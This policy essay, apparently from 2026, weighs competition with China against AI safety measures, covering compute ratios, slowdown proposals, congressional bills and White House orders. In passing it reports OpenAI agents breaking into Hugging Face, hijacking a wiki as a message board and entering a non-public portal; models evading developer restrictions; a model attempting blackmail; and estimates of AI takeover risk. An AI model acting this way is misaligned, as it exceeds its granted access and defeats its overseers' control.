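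This calculation does not fit the past few years well. A lab that did research 1.87 times as fast as its rival would extend its lead by almost a month every month, but the lead of about seven months did not widen steadily between 2023 and early 2026. One explanation is that a follower can copy, so the labs' models are rarely equal in the way Parrack's estimate assumes. Another is that chips have only recently begun to do much of the research. If so, the estimate may describe 2027 better than 2024, but nobody has yet observed this advantage.

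Parrack's second argument, which doesn't depend on research speed, is that even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own. That would supply several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. He adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched only that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). If three American labs each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would fall to 15 to one.

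This argument is most convincing for hacking and office work, where more copies of a model can do more of the job. It is less convincing for factories and drones, where China's industrial base would still matter. Parity in models would also be worse for the United States if Chinese labs could keep stealing each improvement as it appeared. Parrack therefore wants labs to use some of the time they gain to secure their model weights against state spies.

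### OpenAI's lost weeks

A slowdown might also prevent setbacks, which would make up for some of the lost time. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might have been no slower overall.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The company says it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late September it also scrapped the release of its latest model over safety concerns. By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, among other sites. OpenAI eventually warned more than 100 organizations about such activity.

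The two pauses add up to about 25 days, and the earlier one stopped only part of the work. Avoiding them would make up for about two-thirds of the 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 14-day waiting period, but only a fifth of the 126-day delay they estimated for a 60-day one. Counting the canceled release and the staff time spent on repairs would raise these shares, but OpenAI has not published by how much.

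Slowing down to avoid such pauses would help the United States less than it would help OpenAI. The American lead over China depends on whichever American lab is ahead, and Anthropic and Google kept working while OpenAI paused. A slowdown that applied to all three companies would therefore have set the United States back more than OpenAI's pauses did. It would also have prevented those pauses only if OpenAI had used the time to fix its test environments. OpenAI's failure to learn from the warning in May suggests that poor communication between its teams was part of the problem, along with haste.

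### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Both Amodei's limit and Forethought's calculation leave out how an American slowdown would affect China. In the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes.

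An illustrative calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose that China now keeps pace with the United States from a fixed distance behind. Let *h* be the share of its progress that would continue at the same rate whatever American labs did, and suppose the rest slows in step with them. If the United States falls *D* months behind the schedule it would have kept at full speed, its lead shrinks by *h* × *D* months. It therefore loses a lead of *L* months when

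*D* = *L* / *h*.

| Share of Chinese progress that is independent | Delay that uses up a seven-month lead | Lead left after a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7 months | 3 months |
| 50 percent | 14 months | 5 months |
| 25 percent | 28 months | 6 months |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the first row. If half of Chinese progress depended on American models, the United States could take the extra year he wants without needing a larger lead.

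Nobody knows the true share. *America First*, a 2026 essay that makes a similar argument, says that it is speculating and calls for research to measure how much each foreign release depends on American models. The delays to Chinese flagship models after American companies blocked distillation suggest that the dependent share is substantial. Smuggled chips come from the United States, but they work just as well when American research slows, so they count toward the independent share here. China would also have less to copy as it drew closer, so the lower rows are too optimistic.

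Blocking distillation could do more to preserve the American lead than a slowdown would. If distillation supplied half of Chinese progress and American companies stopped it, China would advance at half its former speed. The United States could then slow its own research by half without losing any of its lead. A lab can also continue its research while withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic is now doing with new frontier models. This leaves Chinese developers with nothing new to copy, but the lab loses sales.

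### If China pools its chips or the controls fail

Parrack's comparison of single labs assumes that Chinese companies keep working separately. Beijing could instead combine their chips in one project while American companies continued to compete. An American lab would then need more than a ninth of all American compute to have more than all of China. A hypothetical lab with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much as China, and by the square-root rule it would do research about 1.3 times as fast. That is much less than 1.9 times, but if China used every chip for research, it would have none left to run AI in its factories or armed forces. Parrack estimates that if China pooled only half its chips, a leading American lab could match them with a small fraction of its own compute.

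Failed export controls would be more serious, because they would remove the advantage the argument depends on. If the national ratio fell from nine to four, and the ratio between labs fell in proportion, American research at full effort would be only 1.25 times as fast as Chinese research. At a national ratio of about 2.6, the advantage would disappear. The Institute for Progress found that very heavy chip sales could push the ratio of newly added compute below that level. A slowdown also gives smugglers and Chinese chipmakers more time, so a policy that looks safe at the start may become less safe each year.

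The usual reply is that the United States could speed up again. The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on risk that regulators would loosen if China accelerated and could tighten if China adopted similar rules. This works only if Washington notices a Chinese acceleration in time. Public models give some warning. A commenter in the thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) compared scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, had reached a level that an American model first passed six months earlier, on April 23. Abu Baker concludes that a one-month slowdown would not endanger the lead and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin without China. One month does look safe, but to judge a longer slowdown, analysts would need to know about Chinese labs' unreleased models, which these scores do not cover.

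### Several years, or not at all

The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's proposed law but thinks the resulting delay would be far too short. According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues.

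Stronger limits would gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to independent audits, and then shift it from improving models to serving customers and safety research. It estimates that a 15 percent cap on compute for improving models, starting in January 2027, would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. In its sample disclosure, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on improving models. Cutting that to 15 percent would leave an American lab with about 0.8 times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart, if Parrack's ratio applies. By the square-root rule, the American lab would then work about 9 percent more slowly than the Chinese lab and lose roughly a month of its lead each year. The American lead could in theory absorb that loss, though copying by Chinese labs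 could make the loss larger.

Even so, Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to work out a more durable arrangement. The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and still about 40 percent if the United States slows as much as it can while staying ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures, but if they are anywhere near right, a policy could keep the American lead and still fail badly at making AI safe.

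Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is far shorter than that. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little in Part 2 about international agreements. Neither man bases his view on measurements. Lifland relies on his judgment that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it.

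Other critics think any slowdown goes too far. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with President Trump, who rejected the idea. The objection is serious because the United States would lose time immediately, China would have promised nothing, and a lost lead might be impossible to recover if AI soon improves itself. But how much China gains depends on the length of the delay. In the calculation above, each month of American delay lets China catch up by at most a month, and by less if it relies on American models. The objection is therefore weak against Anthropic's 14-day wait but strong against a year's slowdown without better export controls.

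Lifland would initially go further than Amodei and pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means. That fallback is close to what Amodei proposes from the start. The pause would be riskier, because each month of negotiation could shorten the roughly seven-month US lead by up to a month.

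## How Congress has received these arguments

Amodei's waiting period, like many of the other measures described so far, would need an act of Congress. Advocates therefore direct competitiveness arguments largely at its members, many of whom worry more about China than about AI safety. Four kinds of evidence can show whether the arguments are working, from weakest to strongest:

1. Members repeat them in hearings and articles.
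2. Members sponsor bills that rest on them.
3. Members vote for those bills.
4. Congress passes a law.

Members of Congress can repeat an argument without committing to anything, and sponsoring a bill commits them to little more. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Most bills on any subject never become law.

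Even a vote doesn't show a member's reasons. A senator may want to restrict chip sales out of fear of the Chinese military, anger at Nvidia or a wish to check the president. The clearest sign that these arguments persuaded a member would be support for a safety measure with competition with China given as the reason.

### The House hearing of June 2025

At a June 25, 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that "safety and speed are conflicting values" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Johnson asked how much getting safety right might hurt the country's chances of winning. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars, that reliable AI would likewise attract customers to American companies, and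 that Anthropic had so far seen no tradeoff.

Johnson said, "I want to believe you are right," then asked Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said. Clark's comparison to seat belts was also imperfect, because many AI safeguards protect people other than the user.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI center, made a case better suited to China hawks. He described two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one of "humanity against time" to keep superintelligent AI under control. He wanted deregulation and faster deployment to compete with China, and for the second race, a classified government program to test whether AI could escape control or serve as a weapon. He argued that only speed relative to China matters, so the United States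 could take some care without losing its lead if it also slowed China. Amodei's plan for pacing later relied on much the same reasoning.

Both witnesses also used the backlash argument. Beall cited nuclear power as the precedent, and Clark warned that if Congress set no national rules, an accident could lead to extreme overregulation.

But neither asked for mandatory testing of commercial models. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by an outside party. Clark thought it was too early, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In his written testimony, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025), he stressed that Anthropic's agreement with government testers left the company "full autonomy" over releases. A member who accepted everything Clark said in 2025 would therefore have had no reason to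 vote for a mandate. Almost exactly a year later, Anthropic asked Congress to make independent testing compulsory.

Some members were already worried about AI itself. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said nobody should release advanced AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could benefit from AI that conducts its own research. Clark replied that a system that occasionally tries blackmail should not design its successor, and that the country would lose the race unless it worked on such problems. Beall called AI that builds its own successors a "red line" and wanted government testing at that point. Moran "absolutely" agreed about the red line, then added that the country had to win the race.

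Moran's answer comes closer than anything else in the hearing to showing a competitiveness argument persuading someone, though agreeing with a witness is the weakest kind of evidence of persuasion. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the safety-minded commentator Mowshowitz saw progress in the hearing but still found "way too much obsession with 'beat China'".

### Safeguards that meant chip controls

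Anthropic's next witness, Chhabra, put even more weight on chips. Three of the four recommendations Chhabra gave a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 concerned chips, chipmaking equipment, and Chinese companies' remote access to American computing power and models. The fourth was a set of voluntary standards, agreed with allies, under which developers would test models before release and publish the results. Chhabra used the trusted-export argument to support these standards, expecting that allied customers would prefer American models as a result.

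The House committee met again in April 2026 for a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists the witnesses, who included Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Mahmood (2026) cited OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's accounts of distillation in his testimony. A warning from Anthropic about Chinese copying could therefore find an audience on the right, even while the Trump administration was fighting the company in court.

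At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and American dominance on June 11, 2026, members of both parties warned that the country could lose its edge to China without stronger safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). The safeguards were mostly limits on selling chips, so the hearing was not a clear breakthrough for safety advocates. Several Republicans also argued that restricting American companies too much would help Chinese ones.

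David Feith, the main witness on China, had served on Trump's National Security Council. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) urged the Senate to pass six bills, none of which would require anyone to test an American model. He called Anthropic's Mythos a warning of how powerful AI hacking could become and expected similar developments in biology. Safety advocates conclude from such warnings that the government should test these models, but Feith concluded that China must not get the chips to build them. He said this was consistent with light regulation at home.

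Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that the country must not let China gain an edge. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked him to schedule a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on bills. Scott responded by asking whether Warren was yielding the rest of her time, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats.

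Other Republicans used the race to argue against regulation. Representative Brian Babin of Texas wrote in a July 15 article, *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), that beating China depends on smart policy, not government control. His view matters more than most because he chairs the House science committee, which oversees CAISI's parent agency.

### The freeze on state AI laws

The first big vote came six days after the 2025 House hearing. In May 2025, the House had passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. At the hearing, Beall partly agreed, saying that thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but he also cited polls in which the public wanted federal guardrails. Clark wanted to keep the option of state laws in case Congress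 failed to act.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter, also voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. He had negotiated a shorter freeze with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she abandoned the deal.

Blackburn said that states needed to be free to protect their citizens until Congress passed national rules on privacy and children's online safety. Others objected to Washington overruling the states. Because senators had these other reasons, the vote did not show that all 99 thought safety rules would help the country win. It did show that fear of China was not enough to pass an unpopular measure, which was useful to safety advocates.

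The idea of overriding state AI laws still lost ground. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill later in 2025. By December 2026, none of the three leading frontier-safety bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### Bills against smuggling and copying

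The chip bills have the bipartisan support that safety advocates want. Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the AI Overwatch Act with Warren. The bill would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. Republicans and Democrats also jointly sponsor the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to equip their chips with ways to detect smuggling.

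Their sponsors often talk about the race. Banks told the June hearing that the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later he also called the race a moral one, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

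Members have voted in line with these statements. In January 2026, Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2. The same month, the full House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese firms from renting controlled chips through the cloud. No bill requiring safety tests has received nearly as much support.

Turning these votes into law has been harder. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. In June 2026 all six of Feith's bills were still pending in the Senate, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress to pass three of them.

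Less of this legislation deals with protecting models from theft. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign companies that copy American models through distillation and share warnings with the models' owners. That would help companies detect copying, but it would not set a minimum standard for protecting model weights. None of Feith's six bills would require laboratories to reach the security level RAND considers necessary against state spies.

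### What the defense act did

Some provisions on advanced AI became law in December 2025, in the defense authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year. The act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that match or exceed human abilities. The committee must study how the technology might develop, how people could keep control of it, and what rivals are building. The act also required security standards for the AI the Pentagon buys, covering dangers such as theft and tampering, and required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek off its systems.

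Congress did pass provisions in the defense bill that link competition with China to some kinds of AI safety. Members could vote for these provisions as ordinary military prudence, without accepting that AI companies in general need regulation. The defense bill also passes almost every year, so a small provision inside it needs much less support than it would as a separate bill. The provisions apply to the Pentagon and its suppliers, so a company that doesn't sell to the military can ignore them.

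### Bills that would require testing

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to put them through an Energy Department testing program before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and use of the models by hostile countries. Hawley, a Republican, said that AI must not take priority over national security, civil liberties and workers' protections. China is one threat among several in this argument, which includes almost nothing about winning a race.

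When the two senators pressed for a vote a year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) attributed the new interest to alarm about AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members still could not agree on what to do. By September 29 the separate talks that included Thune had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

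Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

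The critics had a point about the court test, since a judge would probably not have found an imminent catastrophe in the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Amodei outlined a stricter law six weeks later, with licensed testers and the power to stop training. The October draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would accept.

By early December some members were asking for more than the draft had. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

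- The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-led the original version of July 2026, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, said could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. He has not formally joined the revised one.
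- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others on their own initiative.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would permit the pacing Amodei asked for. The Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028, long after many forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research.

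Any bill the current Congress has not passed, including the chip bills, will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then take control, so Trahan and Schiff will have a better chance of getting hearings and votes. They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Which arguments travel

| Supporters' main argument | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
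| State rules would slow the United States against China | Freeze on state AI laws | House passed it; Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Military AI must be secure and under control | Provisions in the 2026 defense act | Law since December 2025 |
| American buyers should get chips before China does | GAIN AI Act | In the Senate's defense bill; left out of the final act |
| China must not get American chips or the tools to make them | AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security acts | Sponsors in both parties; Amodei still asking for passage in late November 2026 |
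| China must not rent American chips abroad | Remote Access Security Act | House passed it, 369 to 22; before the Senate in June 2026 |
| China must not copy American models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Before the Senate in June 2026 |
| Untested AI threatens security, liberties and jobs | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sponsors in both parties; not law |
| The country needs testing, but only a court should block a model | Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |
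| Advanced AI could cause grave harm | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts | Two bills and a discussion draft in December 2026 |

The table supports the idea that chip controls do better than testing mandates, at least up to the point of a vote. Chip bills win sponsors in both parties and large majorities, while testing bills have yet to reach the floor. Weight security has done less well than the amount of talk about theft would suggest. Congress has acted on it only for the Pentagon's suppliers, and members seem more willing to pursue thieves than to tell American companies how to secure their model weights.

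A likely reason Congress has been more receptive to chip controls than to mandatory testing is that a member who votes for chip controls only has to believe that China is a rival, while one who votes for testing must also believe that American models are dangerous and that the government can test them well. Congress has also heard more about chips, partly because Anthropic's own witnesses put them first in 2025. Industry opposition doesn't explain the difference, since Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company, fought the chip bills, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for national safety rules by the summer of 2026.

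The success of chip controls is poor evidence that competitiveness arguments for safety have persuaded anyone. Limiting chip sales to China does not make an American model more secure, more reliable or easier to control. The limits may allow more time for safety work, as Amodei hopes, but Feith and Banks support them so that the United States can move faster than China.

Support for testing has grown since the summer of 2026, mostly for reasons other than competition with China. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats' plans for AI after the election concentrate on its worst harms. Trahan argues that voters are asking for guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Moran, who agreed about the red line in 2025, now offers the weak form of the competitiveness argument as a way to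 win an election, telling Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

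## How the White House and the security establishment have received them

A president can act on some of these arguments without Congress by deciding how agencies test and buy AI, offering companies help against spies, and choosing the terms officials use to discuss the technology.

### From Biden's memorandum to the AI Action Plan

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) describes the memorandum's first aim as ensuring that the United States leads the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This made safety part of the lead rather than a limit on it. In a speech the same day, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the military reliability argument. He said that officials who doubt a system's safety are slower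 to try it, so high standards would speed up adoption.

The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It required the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. Most of its orders were to federal agencies, so a later president could cancel them.

On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover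 for censorship and regulation. But the renamed body, CAISI, kept testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same pattern. Its title began with "Winning the Race", and it called for removing regulations that slowed companies down. Klare describes this as a hands-off policy, which is accurate for commercial rules, but the plan also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and called for research into how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them robust. Its stated reason was that armed forces cannot easily use a system whose behavior nobody can predict, and Sullivan had said much the same nine months earlier.

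### The order that Trump would not sign

In 2026 the administration began to pay more attention to models before their release. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability, and the White House drafted an order on reviewing such models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21. He pulled it after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*.

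Trump worried that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

He signed a revised order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, highlights two changes from the draft. The order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce secretary to the officials the security agencies had to consult.

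The episode is unusually direct evidence that the China objection can weaken a safety measure, since the objection apparently cut the government's time with each model by two-thirds. The longer review would probably have done little to reduce the American lead in models, though, because companies did not have to take part, and those that did could have kept using an unreleased model in their own research.

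### How the voluntary review works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed, sets out a process that starts with a secret test:

1. Security agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
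2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses early.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models. The White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI.

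The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the novelty, because CAISI already tested models by agreement with their developers. The larger change was putting the NSA in charge. The order covers much less than most safety advocates want. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

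The government could still restrict what companies released despite the ban on licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The leading labs had not yet seen the details when companies traveled to Washington on August 4 to review it. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

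Keeping some of the tests secret may be justified, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But keeping the rules secret undermines the trusted-export argument. A hospital in Brazil has little reason to trust an American review if it doesn't know what the reviewers looked for, what counts as passing or whether the developer took part.

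### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mainly about speed, and tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

The memorandum also requires adopted AI to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and it makes research on these qualities a priority. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they set, which AI safety researchers usually call alignment. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it. The memorandum does not use the term "alignment", but an alignment researcher could apply for funding to work on either steerability or controllability.

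The same passage forbids companies to keep the ability to disable or secretly alter AI systems that the armed forces depend on. This responded to the kind of worry behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum treats a model that might malfunction and a supplier that might interfere as parts of one problem, which it calls assurance.

The memorandum's most useful provision for safety advocates gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies to prevent theft. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, attack the companies' defenses in joint exercises, and do security research that companies cannot do alone. RAND had judged in 2024 that companies would probably need this kind of help to protect themselves against the most capable states.

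Klare sees the memorandum and the June 2 order as a move toward caution, because both contain restraints that Trump's earlier directives lacked. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, saying that the memorandum supports civil liberties only in words. They can both be right, since a government can care more about whether its AI works and less about whom it watches. The competitiveness arguments support only the concern about whether AI works.

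### What moved the administration

Klare attributes the change mainly to the models themselves. He cites evidence that advanced models had got around their developers' restrictions, Mythos's hacking ability, and the quarrel with Anthropic over military uses. Law firms that explained the June 2 order to their clients also described it as following reports about models' ability to hack. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) justified the order by describing models that find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help.

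The order's contents also suggest that the advocates' arguments were not its main cause. It addresses the danger Mythos had just demonstrated but omits most of the others on the advocates' list, including biological weapons, even though advocates had asked for tests of that danger for years. The July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to have prompted either of the June documents, but it made the August framework look more urgent.

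Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told The New York Times in February that politics had shifted his way "mostly because the capabilities [of AI models] are increasing", as Klare reports. The remark is more believable because advocacy groups have every reason to claim victories for themselves. But he made it before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is evidence about the general mood and not about the June order.

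The evidence that the advocates influenced policy is mostly that the government's measures resemble their proposals. The Center for AI Policy had campaigned for testing before release, CNAS had urged the government to keep its testers, and RAND had described how to protect model weights. When Mythos alarmed officials, they could draw on existing methods, proposals and staff. The advocates may well have helped make a quick response possible, but nobody has traced a provision of the order or the memorandum to one of their papers. The best-documented outside influence on the order came through calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, who opposed the advocates' position.

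### The answer to the calls for pacing

In September Amodei asked for a slowdown in the research itself, which was much harder for the White House to accept. Trump replied the next day, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning to help with the risks of AI.

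Trump's reasoning reverses the strong form of the competitiveness argument, in which safety helps the country win. A lead gives a country more freedom to be careful, as Amodei argues, but this benefits safety only if the country uses some of its lead to be careful, which Trump had just declined to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position in the same report. He wanted "some guardrails" that would preserve the country's edge over China.

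Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the labs that if they did not want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. The challenge was fair, since their executives were building the technology they warned was dangerous. But Amodei had asked for the government's support because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law.

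Sacks preferred product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability makes companies pay for harm their products cause without delaying releases, which suits someone who worries about China. It works less well against the largest disasters, since no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Sacks also thought fears about AI were overblown and told CBS News that they were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

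The official response came on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It also includes protections against AI getting into systems unintentionally, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

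Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It refers vaguely to future laws, but for now it relies on companies to police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that each company can still define the scope of its own oversight. A company that interprets the accord narrowly could therefore keep its promise while changing very little.

At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Anthropic's Jack Clark had made a similar argument to Congress a year earlier in support of safety work. Huang used it to celebrate an agreement that doesn't slow anyone down, and the agreement will not have worried the companies that buy Nvidia's chips to train larger models.

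Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would eventually cover much smaller firms. Training at that scale does get cheaper every year, but drafters could raise the threshold over time, or exempt companies with modest revenue and research budgets, as Anthropic's June proposal did.

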